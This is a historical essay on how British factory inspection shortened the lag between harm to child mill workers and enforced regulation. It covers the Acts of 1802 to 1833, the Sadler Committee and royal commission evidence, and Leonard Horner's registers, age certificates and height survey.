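# How evidence-gathering inspectorates shortened the lag between technological harm and regulation

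## What regulatory lag is, and where factory law stood before 1832

A factory inspectorate is a permanent body of officials with legal power to enter workplaces, report on them and start proceedings against those who break the law. Britain created its first in August 1833, when Parliament authorised the King to appoint four inspectors for the textile mills. Machine spinning had by then been spreading for about half a century. Between 1802 and 1831, Parliament had passed four main Acts to protect children in the mills, but few owners had much to fear from them. *A History of Factory Legislation* (Hutchins and Harrison, 1911) calls the plan for government inspectors the turning point in that history. Officials who gather evidence plausibly shorten the wait between a harm and a rule against it, but testing this idea requires a definition of the wait.

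Regulatory lag is the time between the first harm from a technology and an enforced rule against it. It has four parts:

- recognition lag, from the harm to evidence that those in authority accept
- decision lag, from accepted evidence to a law
- enforcement lag, from the law to working enforcement
- correction lag, from a known defect in the law to its repair.

The parts can overlap. A legislature may still be arguing over whether a harm exists in one trade while it fixes a bad law covering another. Passing an Act ends the decision lag, but the regulatory lag continues until somebody enforces the Act.

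Nobody can say when machine industry first did harm of its own, so the start of the lag is hard to date. Children worked long hours at home, at spinning wheels and looms, well before there were mills, and some old weavers told a visitor that children had often fared worse under the domestic system. Hutchins and Harrison found no material for a statistical study of child labour in the eighteenth century. The counts below run from the first documented warnings, so they are minimum figures.

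### What "shortened" would have to mean

In its simplest sense, the claim that inspectorates shortened the lag means that the lag was shorter after 1833 than before. The difference is easy to calculate, but it is weak evidence that inspectorates were the cause, because other things changed too. The Reform Act of 1832 gave industrial towns seats in the Commons, and each factory law made the next one easier to argue for.

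A better test compares trades that had inspectors with similar trades that had none, although officials may go first where conditions are worst. An anonymous pamphlet of 1825, which Hutchins and Harrison summarise, gives the usual working day in several Lancashire towns. It was thirteen hours at Oldham, where there had been an inspection, and twelve and a half at nearby Lees, where there had been none. Someone may have inspected Oldham because its hours were already long, or a single visit may have made no difference. A comparison of only two towns cannot show which explanation is right.

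Most people use "shortened" in a third sense, to mean that the lag was shorter than it would have been without the inspectors. No one can observe that directly, and the other two comparisons are useful only so far as they stand in for it. The inspectors also cannot have shortened the wait for their own appointment, so the years before 1833 are the baseline, and only what happened afterwards can be credited to them.

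### Mills, children and inquiries

In a textile mill, a water wheel or steam engine drove machines that prepared, spun or wove fibre. Children known as piecers joined threads that broke during spinning, and others crawled under machines that were often still running to clear away waste. Many of the youngest were parish apprentices, meaning pauper children and orphans whom the Poor Law authorities bound to a mill owner, who housed and fed them. About 20,000 apprentices worked in cotton mills in 1800, according to the UK Parliament's *Early factory legislation*. The law treated apprentices very differently from "free" children, who lived with their families and worked for wages.

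Even basic numbers were in dispute. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Lord Kenyon told the House of Lords on 25 February 1819 that 50,000 people around Manchester had an interest in the question, a third of them under sixteen. Earl Grosvenor, on the other side, said that two-thirds of factory workers were under sixteen. Kenyon also said that more than three-quarters of Lancashire's factories worked children fourteen and a half hours a day, usually at 76 to 80 degrees Fahrenheit.

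Parliament had two established ways of resolving such disputes. A select committee is a group of members who hear witnesses and report to their House. The Crown appoints the members of a royal commission, who may travel to take evidence on the spot. Both disband after reporting, whereas an inspectorate remains and can check whether people obey the law that an inquiry produced. Until 1833 Parliament investigated the mills only through select committees.

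### Warnings and laws from 1784 to 1831

On 3 April 1833 Lord Ashley, who had taken over the campaign for a ten-hour day, opposed a motion for a royal commission on factory children. He told the Commons that the subject had been under discussion for forty years, and he recounted its history. His account, as Hansard reports it, is mostly accurate and a convenient baseline.

Thomas Percival, a doctor, wrote resolutions dated 25 January 1796 for the Manchester Board of Health, which local medical men had formed the year before. He wrote that children in the large cotton factories were especially liable to catch fever and carry it home. Even where there was no disease, he argued, close confinement, hot or impure air, night work and long days damaged health. He added that the children got no schooling. Some mills already had good rules, which Percival took as proof that these harms were avoidable.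 He proposed applying to Parliament for "a general system of laws" if other methods seemed unlikely to work.

In 1784 a fever broke out in the cotton works at Radcliffe, and the county magistrates asked Percival and his colleagues to investigate. Their report named the overwork of children as one of the things that made the fever worse. The magistrates then resolved to refuse parish apprenticeships to mills that worked children at night or more than ten hours a day. Hutchins and Harrison thought this was the earliest attempt by any public body to limit children's hours. The response was quick, but it was local and covered only apprentices.

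Sir Robert Peel, a mill owner and the father of the later prime minister, carried the first factory Act through Parliament in June 1802 with little opposition. Ashley overstated the similarity when he described its terms as much the same as those of his own bill, since its twelve-hour limit covered only apprentices. Parliament had long supervised pauper children, and members saw the measure as an extension of the Poor Law. When one member proposed to cover all factories and everyone in them, others objected that a law about apprentices should not regulate free labour.

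Robert Owen, who ran the New Lanark mills in Scotland, drafted a bill in 1815 for all textile mills with twenty or more workers. He wanted a minimum age of ten, documentary proof of age, a day of ten and a half hours for those under eighteen, and paid, qualified inspectors. Peel took up the bill, and a Commons committee heard evidence in 1816. A bill passed the Commons in 1818, a general election intervened, and Lords committees sat in 1818 and 1819. The Act of July 1819 left out the inspectors and covered only cotton mills, with a minimum age of nine and a twelve-hour day for those under sixteen.

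Owen blamed the inquiries for the delay. Peel, he wrote, "most unwisely consented to a committee", which gave the opposition time to organise. The quality of some of the evidence supports him. The masters had hired doctors to examine the children, and Ashley quoted one who had seen 1,170 of them in nine hours, or one every 28 seconds. Another medical witness, asked whether a child could safely stand for twenty-three hours, replied that the question was "one of great doubt". But the committees also left a solid record. The Lords printed lists of workers, mill by mill, from which Douglas Galbi has compiled data on 8,225 people in 23 factories. Hansard records that when Kenyon brought the bill back in June 1819, he could cite sworn evidence of fourteen- to sixteen-hour days and rooms at nearly 90 degrees. By then Parliament knew a good deal about the harm, but it had no regular supply of evidence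 about who was breaking the law.

Ashley made one clear mistake, about the Acts that Sir John Cam Hobhouse promoted. One passed in 1825 and another in 1831, but Ashley described a bill moved in 1825 that did not pass until October 1830. Hansard's index for the *Cotton Factories Bill* shows the later measure before the Commons between March and July 1831. The new Act replaced the old ones from 1 November 1831, so Ashley probably meant October 1831. The 1831 bill originally covered wool and silk as well, but opposition from Scottish members and West of England woollen manufacturers reduced it to cotton alone.

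| Act | Mills covered | Longest day, without meals | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Cotton and woollen, with 3 apprentices or 20 other workers | 12 hours, apprentices only | Two unpaid visitors for each county or district |
| 1819 | Cotton | 12 hours under age 16 | Local justices, on complaint |
| 1825 | Cotton | 12 hours under 16, 9 on Saturdays | Justices, except mill owners and their fathers and sons |
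| 1831 | Cotton | 12 hours under 18 | As in 1825, with owners' brothers also excluded; employers keep a register of hours |
| 1833 | Most textile mills with mechanical power | 12 hours under 18, 9 for younger children | Four salaried inspectors |

### Why the early Acts failed

In section 17 of the Factories Act 1833, Parliament conceded that the 1802 provisions for appointing visitors "were not duly carried into execution". It said owners had evaded the law partly for want of "proper Visitors or Officers whose special Duty it was to enforce their Execution". There were also other causes.

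The Factory Act 1802 gave mill visitors real power on paper. It required the justices of each county to appoint two every year, normally a justice and a clergyman, neither connected to a mill. The visitors could enter a mill at any time of day or during working hours, and they reported in writing to the county court. The Act provided no salary and set no minimum number of visits. The fine for breaking its rules was £2 to £5, while the fine for obstructing a visitor was £5 to £10, so an owner did better to admit the visitor and pay for any violations he found.

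Many counties did appoint visitors at first. According to Joanna Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts*, the Lords committee documented in 1819 that appointments had tailed off, the remaining visitors rarely reported, and fewer and fewer owners registered their mills as the Act required. Peel was one of the few who still did. *Two steps forward, one step back*, a history by the former factory inspector David Eves, stresses local ties. Many justices owned mills, and a clergyman might have the owner in his congregation. The rule against interested visitors did not cover friendships between visitors and owners. Still, Hutchins and Harrison found reports from some justices who took the job seriously. One complained of sixteen apprentices in a bedroom fit for eight, but he gave no measurement of the room, so there was little that others could check.

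Steam power weakened the Act as much as idle visitors did. Remote water mills had needed apprentices because there was little labour nearby. Steam mills stood in towns, where owners could hire free children and avoid the cost of housing them. A Bolton magistrate who looked into 29 local mills reported in 1819 that twenty had no apprentices but together employed 550 children under fourteen. Even a diligent visitor could not have limited these children's hours, because the Act's limit applied only to apprentices.

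The Act of 1819 extended protection to free children but dropped routine visits. An official could enter a mill only after two witnesses had sworn that it was breaking the law. According to Hansard, William Smith told the Commons in May 1825 that the former measure had failed because visiting magistrates had no power to inspect cotton mills. His claim is wrong about the Act of 1802 but broadly right about the Act of 1819. Eleven days later, Hansard records, Hobhouse said that the 1819 Act had produced only two convictions and contained no means of compelling witnesses to attend. George Philips, who opposed any further regulation, admitted that owners had evaded the Act in many respects, though he blamed the least respectable mills.

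Enforcement thus depended on informers, and only the workers could see what went on inside. An informer received half the fine, or £5 to £10 at the later rates, but risked dismissal and, by the workers' own testimony, being refused work anywhere in the district. Many adult workers also had a reason to stay silent. In seventy Lancashire mills, about half of the workers under eighteen were employed and paid by an adult operative rather than directly by the mill owner. A spinner with three piecers could send them out one at a time and keep his machine running for an extra hour or more, and the owner could then say that no child had exceeded twelve hours. Parliament also shortened the time for making a complaint, from three months under the Act of 1819 to two months in 1825 and three weeks in 1831.

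These laws had some effect in some places. One witness in 1832 said that Manchester's mills generally obeyed the law, with one or two exceptions, while mills eight or ten miles away broke it openly. Speakers at a meeting in Manchester that year attributed what obedience there was to a private association that prosecuted offenders. The Acts also mattered as precedent. Innes argues that after 1802 reformers could treat the principle of regulation as settled and argue only about its reach, and the debates support her. Lord Liverpool, the prime minister, told the Lords in 1819 that they would be introducing no new principle.

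### Counting the years

Thirty-seven years and seven months passed between Percival's resolutions of 25 January 1796 and the Act of 29 August 1833. The gap is 49 years if counted from the Radcliffe fever of 1784.

The enforcement lag, between the first Act and the first salaried inspectors, took up 31 years of that time, more than four-fifths of the total. Apprentices got a law after six years, but free children in cotton mills waited 23 years for a limit on their hours, and those in woollen mills waited the full 37. The remedy was already known. Percival and his colleague John Ferriar had called for strict inspection of factories in the 1790s, and Owen had put paid inspectors into his draft 18 years before Parliament adopted them.

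The figure of 37 years understates the lag, because it runs to the passing of the Act rather than to working enforcement. The inspectors of 1833 could enter any mill at work, by day or night, and examine people on oath, but there were only four of them. According to the UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act*, there were 4,000 mills, and evasion remained widespread.

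## Witness testimony and the sworn field inquiry, 1832 to 1833

In December 1831 Michael Sadler, a Tory member of Parliament, introduced a bill to limit the working day of children and young people in factories to ten hours. A select committee inquired into the mills in 1832, bringing witnesses to Westminster but hearing only one side. A royal commission followed in 1833. It went to the manufacturing districts, took evidence on oath, sent mill owners a questionnaire and measured children. Opponents of reform, who had rejected the committee's inquiry, found the commission's much harder to dismiss.

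### The Sadler Committee

Sadler did not want an inquiry because he thought the case already proved, but the Commons sent his bill to a select committee in the spring of 1832, with him as chairman. According to Hansard, Joseph Hume said that summer that he had pressed for the committee because the bill limited the hours of people of sixteen or eighteen as well as those of children. He would have immediately accepted a bill about children of nine or ten.

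The members agreed that Sadler should call his witnesses first and that the mill owners should reply afterwards. His hearings filled the rest of the session, and the evidence appeared in print without the owners' reply. Hutchins and Harrison point out that the owners' interests were well represented on the committee. But the owners' allies could not call witnesses until Sadler had finished. Samuel Kydd, in *The History of the Factory Movement* (1857), counts 89 witnesses and 11,618 questions. Encyclopedia.com's *Factory Act* gives 87 witnesses, 60 of them workers, including three women.

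Scott and Baltzly (1930) observe in their selection from the evidence that many of the questions were leading, and that Sadler knew what the witnesses had to tell and meant to bring it out. Matthew Crabtree, a blanket manufacturer of 22, had worked in a mill from the age of eight. He was asked whether even a humane overlooker would have to beat children to keep them attentive at the end of such long days. Crabtree agreed and added a reason that was not in the question. The machine turned out wool at a fixed rate, and the man in charge had to keep up with it, so he strapped the children when they grew drowsy.

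Samuel Coulson, who had three daughters in a worsted mill, gave more precise evidence, which The Peel Web reproduces in *Minutes of the evidence taken before the Committee on the Factories*. For about six weeks in the busy season, the girls worked from three in the morning until ten or half past ten at night, with an hour of breaks in all. Their ordinary day ran from six in the morning to half past eight at night. The longer hours raised each girl's weekly pay from 3s. to 3s. 7½d., roughly a farthing for each extra hour. The girls had worked these hours little more than a year before, and an employer could have checked Coulson's account against his wage book.

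Other witnesses described conditions from much earlier. Elizabeth Bentley, who was 23, said she had started in a Leeds flax mill at six, which would have been in about 1815. Crabtree's four years in the mill had ended by about 1822. None of the witnesses spoke on oath, although the Lords' committees of 1818 and 1819 had heard sworn evidence.

Those who testified also risked their jobs. Sadler told the Commons during the hearings that employers had discharged witnesses, including some who had spoken well of them. His opponents saw an incentive to testify, since each witness received nine shillings a day plus travelling expenses. The daily payment alone was three times what one of Coulson's daughters earned in an ordinary week.

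### The attack of 3 April 1833

Sadler lost his seat at the next election, and Lord Ashley took over the bill. On 3 April 1833 John Wilson Patten, a member for Lancashire, asked the Commons to request a royal commission before going further. According to Hansard, he said that Sadler had called about eighty witnesses, 51 of them from in and around Leeds. He said the evidence included nothing about the West of England and very little about Scotland, and that 15 of the 21 medical men lived in London and had little or no practical experience of mills. Patten also alleged that the people who picked witnesses locally had orders to send only those they could rely on, and that a committee member had sent one unhelpful woman home without hearing her evidence.

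Patten's most damaging charge concerned a badly deformed man who had told the committee that factory work had crippled him, and whose story had moved the public more than any other. Patten said he could prove that a wrestling injury was the cause, but he offered no proof in the debate. His figures on where the witnesses came from were a stronger criticism. Nearly two-thirds came from the district around a single town, in a wool and flax area, while cotton mills elsewhere employed children on a large scale.

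Thomas Gisborne attacked the medical evidence by comparing the length of the questions and answers. The questions put to the surgeon Benjamin Brodie filled 131 lines and his answers 71, and another surgeon's longest answer was seven words. The measure is crude, but it suggests that the questioner supplied much of the content.

Gisborne was less successful with the evidence from Wales. He called it incredible that children there worked for twenty-four hours and then rested for the next twenty-four. Charles Wynn then read out statements from a coroner's inquest at Newtown, which someone had given him to contradict the committee's evidence. Several local mill owners had told the coroner that the thirty-six-hour shift a surgeon had reported to the committee was impossible. But one of them, George Green, supported the account that Gisborne had just dismissed. He had known children work twenty-four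 hours in succession by their own choice, and said that they sometimes worked through the night to have the next day free.

Ashley replied that he did not need the workers' testimony. He relied on doctors, and claimed that at least ninety with connections to the cotton districts had supported such a measure. He also accused the owners of producing worse evidence, notably from the doctor who saw 1,170 people in nine hours. Workers with deformities later told the Lords that they had been sent out of the way before the owners' doctors arrived.

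The economist W. H. Hutt defended the masters' doctors in *The Factory System of the Early Nineteenth Century* (1926). He argued that they had at least observed factory children, whereas six of the nine doctors who testified in 1816 admitted that they knew mills only by hearsay. Hutt thought the doctor who would not rule out a twenty-three-hour day was refusing to name a limit he had not observed. Hutt is right that general opinions from London physicians were weak evidence. But an examination lasting less than half a minute was hardly better, especially if the mill had removed its worst cases beforehand.

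Some members expected a commission to meet the same obstacle. John Fielden, who had started work in his father's cotton mill at ten, predicted that owners would put their mills into a condition "they were never in at any other time". Ashley doubted that commissioners could make unwilling witnesses speak. Thomas Spring Rice, for the government, promised that if anyone refused to answer, Parliament would pass a short Act to compel them, on oath if necessary. Patten amended his motion to require the "utmost despatch", so that the House could legislate in the same session. The amended motion passed by 74 votes to 73.

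### How the Commission worked

Kydd lists fifteen commissioners. They included Edwin Chadwick and Thomas Southwood Smith, both followers of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, and Leonard Horner, who later became a factory inspector. A Central Board issued instructions to civil and medical commissioners, who took evidence in the districts.

The Factory Commissioners' instructions ran to 43 pages, according to a library catalogue. *The Times* ridiculed them on 3 June 1833, quoting questions for married women about miscarriages and about births that required instruments. Kydd, who sided with the reformers, also thought the questions indelicate, but he recognised that the Central Board wanted to test what doctors from factory districts had told Sadler's committee about difficult births.

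The district commissioners examined witnesses in private and took their own notes, as judges did. Hansard for 3 June records Ashley's protest that the House had expected open hearings, a shorthand writer and a copy of the instructions. Lord Althorp, the chancellor of the exchequer, admitted that he had forgotten to supply the instructions, but defended private hearings by saying that the country was in an excited state. Privacy might have protected workers from their employers, though Ashley said that the workers wanted publicity. It also meant that nobody could challenge what an owner told a commissioner.

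Organised workers in Manchester and Leeds refused to take part in the Commission's inquiry. In a protest that Kydd prints, the Manchester workers complained that owners could answer written questions in their own counting-houses without an oath, while workers who told the truth would lose their jobs and find their names posted at other mills. In Leeds the campaigner Richard Oastler asked whether the commissioners would indemnify workers who gave evidence. John Drinkwater, one of the commissioners, admitted this was an important difficulty but had no solution. On 16 May some 3,000 factory children gathered outside the commissioners' hotel in Leeds to deliver a protest. The boycott probably tilted the Commission's evidence towards the owners, which makes its eventual findings against them more persuasive.

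The questionnaire for mill owners had 27 questions, which Alta the Genealogist's *J. & T.C. Wrigley* reprints. They covered:

- the mill's source of power, its workforce and its wages
- starting and finishing times, and whether the machinery stopped for meals
- how the mill made up time lost through accidents or lack of water
- fines, holidays and corporal punishment
- whether two sets of children had ever relieved each other during one adult shift
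- how many hours the machinery had run in each quarter of 1830, 1831 and 1832.

The last of these asked for a figure that could be compared with the owner's account of his normal working day. But replies were voluntary. *Gender bias in nineteenth-century England*, a study of factory children's heights and earnings, estimates that perhaps a quarter of factories replied and suggests that large employers were over-represented. The Central Board had told the district commissioners to visit as many small factories as they could, which would have corrected some of this bias.

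### Measuring the children

Reformers said that factory work stunted children. John Cowell, one of the commissioners, tested this by collecting the ages, heights, weights and earnings of about 1,300 children at three Sunday schools, two in the Manchester area and one in Stockport. Of these children, 1,133 worked in factories and just under 200 did not. Samuel Stanway tabulated the results and calculated averages. Hutt reports that the two groups had the same average height, and that the factory children weighed slightly less. Cowell attributed the difference in weight to the lightness of factory work.

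The comparison has several weaknesses. It included only 84 boys from outside the factories, spread over many ages. Sunday school pupils probably came from the better-off part of the working class, according to *Gender bias in nineteenth-century England*. The factory children among them earned considerably more than those in the mill owners' returns, and the older boys outside the factories included a joiner, a grocer and a tailor. Some of this selection affected both groups, so it does not by itself explain why their heights matched. But a survey held on Sundays would have missed children who were too ill or tired to attend, and many who had already been forced out of the mills by injury.

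Height is an imperfect measure of harm from work because it also depends on food and disease, and it responds most strongly to conditions before the age of two and during the adolescent growth spurt. Children earned about 28% of household income in factory families, compared with less than 5% in low-wage farming families. This extra income could have bought better food, which would have hidden some of the damage from long hours. Cowell's figures are evidence against the claim that mills visibly stunted the population, but they do not show that the work was harmless.

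### What the Commission found

The Commission's first report reached the Commons on 28 June 1833. Its account of working hours, reproduced in part in the Peel Web's *Report of the Commissioners on the employment of children in factories*, was less dramatic than Sadler's because it described ordinary practice, while Sadler had collected the worst cases. The regular day in Manchester was twelve hours, not counting meals. In Leeds it was seldom less than twelve and occasionally thirteen, while carpet and clothing factories in the western district mostly worked eleven to twelve. These figures do not contradict Coulson's account, which described six exceptional weeks.

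Some of the earlier testimony proved unreliable. Harbor's *Why was legislation to improve factory conditions enacted between 1833 and 1850* recounts that Joseph Hebergam had told Sadler's committee he met with frequent accidents, but explained when questioned again that he had meant hurting his knuckles. Hutt adds that only one of Sadler's three Manchester witnesses would repeat his evidence to the Commission, and he would not do so on oath. The commissioners judged his evidence "absolutely false". A refusal to testify again is harder to interpret, because employers had dismissed people for testifying the first time.

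Even so, the commissioners recommended a law, and Kydd prints their three reasons. First, children worked the same hours as adults. Second, in many cases this did permanent physical damage and left them unable to get an adequate education. Third, the children were not free agents, because their parents hired them out and took their wages. The third reason mattered to people who believed the state should not interfere in bargains between adults. A regular twelve-hour day was enough to support all three reasons, without proof of cruelty or of nineteen-hour days. Hutchins and Harrison add that the commissioners found the existing law "almost entirely inoperative".

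The commissioners did not endorse the ten-hours bill, which they thought went too far in some respects and not far enough in others. The government argued that ten hours was too long for young children, and its Act allowed them only nine. Patten had already suggested in April that mills could use relays, with one set of children replacing another while the adults kept working. Sadler warned the commissioners in a letter that relays would lead to constant evasion that no law could effectively prevent.

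Hutt considered Sadler's report one-sided and accused later historians of relying on it while ignoring the Commission, which he thought had answered nearly all the charges. He was right about the selection of witnesses and the lack of an oath. He also complained that Sadler had presented old abuses as current ones. That is fair about Bentley and Crabtree, but not about Coulson or Abraham Whitehead, a clothier from near Holmfirth who had seen children coming home between ten and eleven at night that same winter.

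Hutt's account of the Commission is itself selective. He stresses its finding that the operatives, rather than the masters, were responsible for what deliberate cruelty there was. Crabtree had told Sadler much the same, while explaining how the pace of the machine led to the beatings. Hutt does not mention the commissioners' conclusion that long hours had done lasting physical harm in a great number of cases. Charles Wing, a critic of the factories writing in 1837, argued that the Commission had confirmed Sadler's evidence, and Kydd agreed. They were largely right about hours, health and schooling, but the Commission gave them little support on systematic cruelty.

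R. H. Greg, a mill owner and fierce critic of Sadler's committee, gave the best sign that the second inquiry had changed the argument. Hutt quotes him calling the Commission's findings "an official and authenticated mass of evidence to which all must bow". The owners had never accepted Sadler's evidence in that way. This was close to the end of the recognition lag for factory children.

### Who proposed inspectors

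The proposal for factory inspectors, which became law in 1833, came partly from mill owners. Some witnesses before the Commission recommended that officers inspect factories at regular intervals, with full power to enforce the law. Hutchins and Harrison record the commissioners' rather cynical explanation that the idea came chiefly from owners who wanted their competitors' hours reduced to match their own.

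The owners wanted inspectors who lived locally and had sole power to decide complaints. The commissioners rejected this as too expensive and proposed inspectors who would travel around the manufacturing districts. Hutchins and Harrison think Chadwick, a keen advocate of central administration, was probably responsible for making the inspectors officials of the central government. Travelling officials also had fewer of the local ties that had weakened the visitors of 1802. The basic idea went back to Owen's draft bill.

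Ashley's bill required owners to submit a quarterly register of working hours, with a sworn declaration that they had obeyed the law. It also raised the fines and the informers' rewards, and provided for prison after a third offence. Oastler had even recommended flogging and the pillory. None of this would have overcome workers' long-standing reluctance to inform. The campaigners for a ten-hour day distrusted the proposed inspectors and, according to Harbor, saw them as agents of the manufacturers.

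### Did the Commission delay the law?

Ashley's supporters called the Commission a device for killing the bill. William Duncombe told the Commons on 3 April that unless they legislated on the evidence they already had, they would get no bill at all. The suspicion was reasonable, because the committee of 1832 had delayed the reformers by a session, and three years had passed between the committee of 1816 and the Act of 1819. Kydd believed that some opponents wanted an inquiry simply to gain time.

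The dates do not support Duncombe's prediction. The commissioners reported 86 days after the vote, and the Act passed 62 days later, on 29 August 1833, within the session that Patten's amended motion had specified. The whole process took less than five months, so the Commission could have added no more than that to the decision lag, whatever some of its supporters intended. It also gave Parliament a factual basis that even a hostile owner accepted, and a plan for inspection that Ashley's bill had lacked.

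Some of the Act's protections did not take effect immediately. The Act banned night work for those under eighteen from 1 January 1834. Its nine-hour limit covered children under eleven in the first year, under twelve in the second and under thirteen only in the third. The reformers also failed to win their main demand, a ten-hour limit. People aged thirteen to seventeen could still work twelve hours a day, and Parliament did not pass a ten-hour limit until 1847.

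## Registers, certificates and measurements kept by the first inspectors

The royal commission of 1833 collected one large body of evidence and disbanded. The inspectors who followed continually needed new evidence about particular mills on particular days, strong enough to support a conviction. Most of the Act's limits depended on a worker's age, and a child's age was one of the hardest facts to establish.

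### What the Act let an inspector learn

In section 17 of the Act of 1833, the UK Parliament gave inspectors the right to enter factories, which let them see who worked at the machines. They could question children and adults on the spot, under oath if necessary, and bring anyone they chose to help, such as a surgeon. Witnesses who ignored a summons or refused to be examined could be imprisoned for up to two months. Sadler's committee had heard no sworn evidence, and owners had been free to ignore the commission's questionnaire.

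The law limited working hours over the whole day, but an inspector could see only what was happening during a visit. Section 18 therefore required inspectors to make every mill keep a register of its children, which they could read and copy at any time. It recorded each child's sex, hours of attendance and absences through sickness. Children on the nine-hour day also had to bring a weekly ticket from a schoolmaster, confirming two hours' schooling on six days out of seven. The tickets gave the inspector a second record of where a child had been.

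Inspectors could also order an owner to record other information about the work and send it to them, and they could make rules binding everyone under the Act. An inspector could therefore demand better books, without waiting for a new law, if the existing ones did not show what he needed to know. Leonard Horner did this when he took over the Lancashire district in 1836. *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration* (Cawood, 2020) reports that he published model registers and time books in the London Gazette and the local newspapers. He had to visit a printer himself to get the time registers made.

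Section 24 made one offence much easier to prove. If a child on the nine-hour day stayed inside the mill's outer walls for longer than nine hours, the owner was liable "without any Evidence of the Employment of such Child". The inspector therefore had to show only that the child had been there that long. The exceptions were schoolrooms, open yards and waiting rooms without machinery.

Under section 34 an inspector could try cases as well as investigate them. He could convict on what he had seen and fine an owner up to £20. The owner could appeal only if the case concerned forged documents. As judge, he also heard the owner's explanation and could compel witnesses to test it. Parliament removed this judicial power in 1844.

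Section 45 required each inspector to keep minutes of all his visits and to report to the home secretary at least twice a year on the state of the mills and whether they obeyed the law. The four inspectors also had to meet twice a year and make their rules as uniform as they could. The government thus received regular reports on the same subjects from the whole country, which no select committee or royal commission had provided.

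The 1833 Act set a maximum fine of £10 for obstructing an inspector, half the maximum for breaking the rules he enforced. An owner with serious violations to hide might therefore do better to keep the inspector out, whereas under the 1802 Act it had been better to let the visitor in.

### Four inspectors for 4,000 mills

Each inspector had about 1,000 mills to cover. In 1835 the textile factories employed 56,000 children under thirteen, roughly 16% of their workforce, according to figures in *Gender bias in nineteenth-century England*. The inspectors had assistants, at first under the title of superintendents and after 1844 as sub-inspectors. Martin, in *Leonard Horner*, gives their numbers:

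| Year | Assistants |
|---|---|
| 1833 | 8 |
| 1845 | 15 |
| 1864 | 20 |
| 1868 | 35 |
| 1878 | 55 |

The original eight officers averaged about 330 mills each. The number of officers grew after 1864, but Parliament was extending the law to other industries at the same time, so the growth does not mean that textile mills received closer attention.

Under the 1833 Act, the inspectors' assistants had much weaker powers than the inspectors. They could enter the schoolroom and the counting-house, where the owner kept his books, but not any part of the mill used for manufacturing. Only the four inspectors, who covered the whole United Kingdom, had a legal right to go in and watch the children work.

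The first four inspectors had to move quickly. Cawood reports that Horner inspected 596 mills in the five weeks after he took up his Lancashire post. That is about twenty every working day, so either his superintendents made many of the visits or most were very short.

Paperwork also took time. In August 1838 the House of Commons ordered returns showing how many people each factory employed and what power drove its machines. One of Horner's four superintendents spent more than a month copying and classifying the replies, and Horner expected the job to take nearly as long again. The inspectors' power to demand information made them a source of national statistics, but staff could not visit factories during the weeks they spent on the returns.

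### Leonard Horner

Horner worked in business for about 25 years, mostly in his family's linen firm, before becoming an inspector. He was a serious geologist, elected to the Royal Society at 28, and had spent four quarrelsome years running the new University of London. Friends among the Whigs, the governing party, helped him get a place on the 1833 commission and then, that November, a post as inspector. He served first in Scotland, Ireland and the far north of England, moved to Lancashire in 1836 and retired in 1859.

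In May 1833 Horner wrote to his daughter from the Gloucestershire mills that the children there were rosy-cheeked and well fed, and that any interference "would be sure to do harm". In December 1859 he told Edwin Chadwick that nine-tenths of the employers of children cared nothing about them. Cawood attributes this change to what Horner found in Lancashire. Having changed his mind, he is a more persuasive witness than someone who had always wanted the law, although by the 1850s he was as committed as any campaigner.

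Horner preferred persuasion to prosecution. Martin describes how Horner dealt with missing notices and problems with age certificates by using personal influence and extracting promises. He was readier to go to court over long hours, but only after persuasion had failed or an owner had broken his word. Offences settled by persuasion led to no conviction, so court records must understate the law-breaking that inspectors knew about.

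### Certificates of age

From March 1836, when the last stage of the nine-hour limit took effect, a mill could not employ a child under thirteen without a surgeon's certificate. The child had to appear before a local surgeon or physician, who certified that the child had "the ordinary strength and appearance" of a child of at least nine. An inspector or magistrate countersigned the certificate. Anyone between thirteen and eighteen who worked more than nine hours needed a certificate of age, and the inspector could prescribe its form.

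The certificate for younger children was a poor test of age, since a sturdy eight-year-old could pass while a frail ten-year-old could fail. At thirteen the incentive to cheat was stronger, because a child who passed could work twelve hours instead of nine, which meant more wages for the parents and more labour for the employer. Any local surgeon could sign, even one connected with the mill, until the *Factories Act 1844* let inspectors appoint the certifying surgeons and barred any surgeon with a financial interest in a factory.

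Documents were little help in proving children's ages. Kirby (2014), in *Certifying Surgeons, Children's Ages and Physical Growth*, explains that parish registers recorded baptisms, which might take place long after birth. Civil registration of births in England and Wales began too late to give nine-year-olds reliable proof of age before 1846, or thirteen-year-olds before about 1850. In Scotland, the age limits could not be enforced in practice until the mid-1860s. The early civil registers also contained invented entries, because registrars earned a fee for each entry.

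Fraud was common enough for members of Parliament to complain about it. J. S. Poulter told the Commons in May 1836 that people dressed children up to look older, and that he could name eleven-year-olds with certificates for thirteen. Spartacus Educational's *Factory Inspectors* quotes his speech alongside a letter to Horner from James Harrison, a factory surgeon in Preston. Harrison said he seldom heard the truth about children near the age limit, so he required a height of at least 4 feet 1 inch for a certificate of eleven, 4 feet 2 for twelve and 4 feet 3 for thirteen.

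Horner went further and told surgeons to judge age by strength and appearance alone. The government's law officers decided that this did not conform with the spirit of the Act. Hansard for 20 March 1837 records Lord John Russell, the home secretary, telling the Commons that he had ordered Horner to comply. Russell thought that Horner had only wanted to prevent fraud. The law officers had a good case, since section 15 excused an employer without a certificate if the worker turned out to be old enough. But their ruling allowed the baptismal certificates that families were forging to be used as evidence. Horner only partly complied. Martin notes that as late as 1852 he was still telling his surgeons, "probably quite illegitimately", to rely on physical signs and to accept documents only in disputed cases.

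He also experimented with using teeth to judge children's ages. The main advocate of that method was Edwin Saunders, a London dentist unconnected with the work of Robert Saunders, the factory inspector. Edwin Saunders made his case to the members of both Houses of Parliament in an 1837 pamphlet, *The Teeth a Test of Age*. He had collected statistics by examining a large number of children's mouths, and *The Teeth from a Medico-Legal Aspect* (1883) reports that later collections generally confirmed them. An anonymous review in January 1838, also headed *The Teeth a Test of Age*, praised the pamphlet. The reviewer thought that every test yet proposed would be useless on its own in a large proportion of cases.

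### Measuring 16,402 children

Horner wanted a standard that any surgeon could apply. He looked abroad for a table of children's heights and found nothing usable, so on 12 October 1836 he asked the surgeons to make one in their spare time. They were to measure only working-class children in ordinary health whose real ages they knew "with tolerable certainty", and to group the measurements by sex and half-year of age. The results appeared in March 1837 and covered 8,361 boys and 8,041 girls aged eight to fourteen. *The Physical Stature of Children in Northern English Factory Districts, 1837* (Kirby, 2010) transcribes the height tables, which divide the children between large towns, small towns and rural districts.

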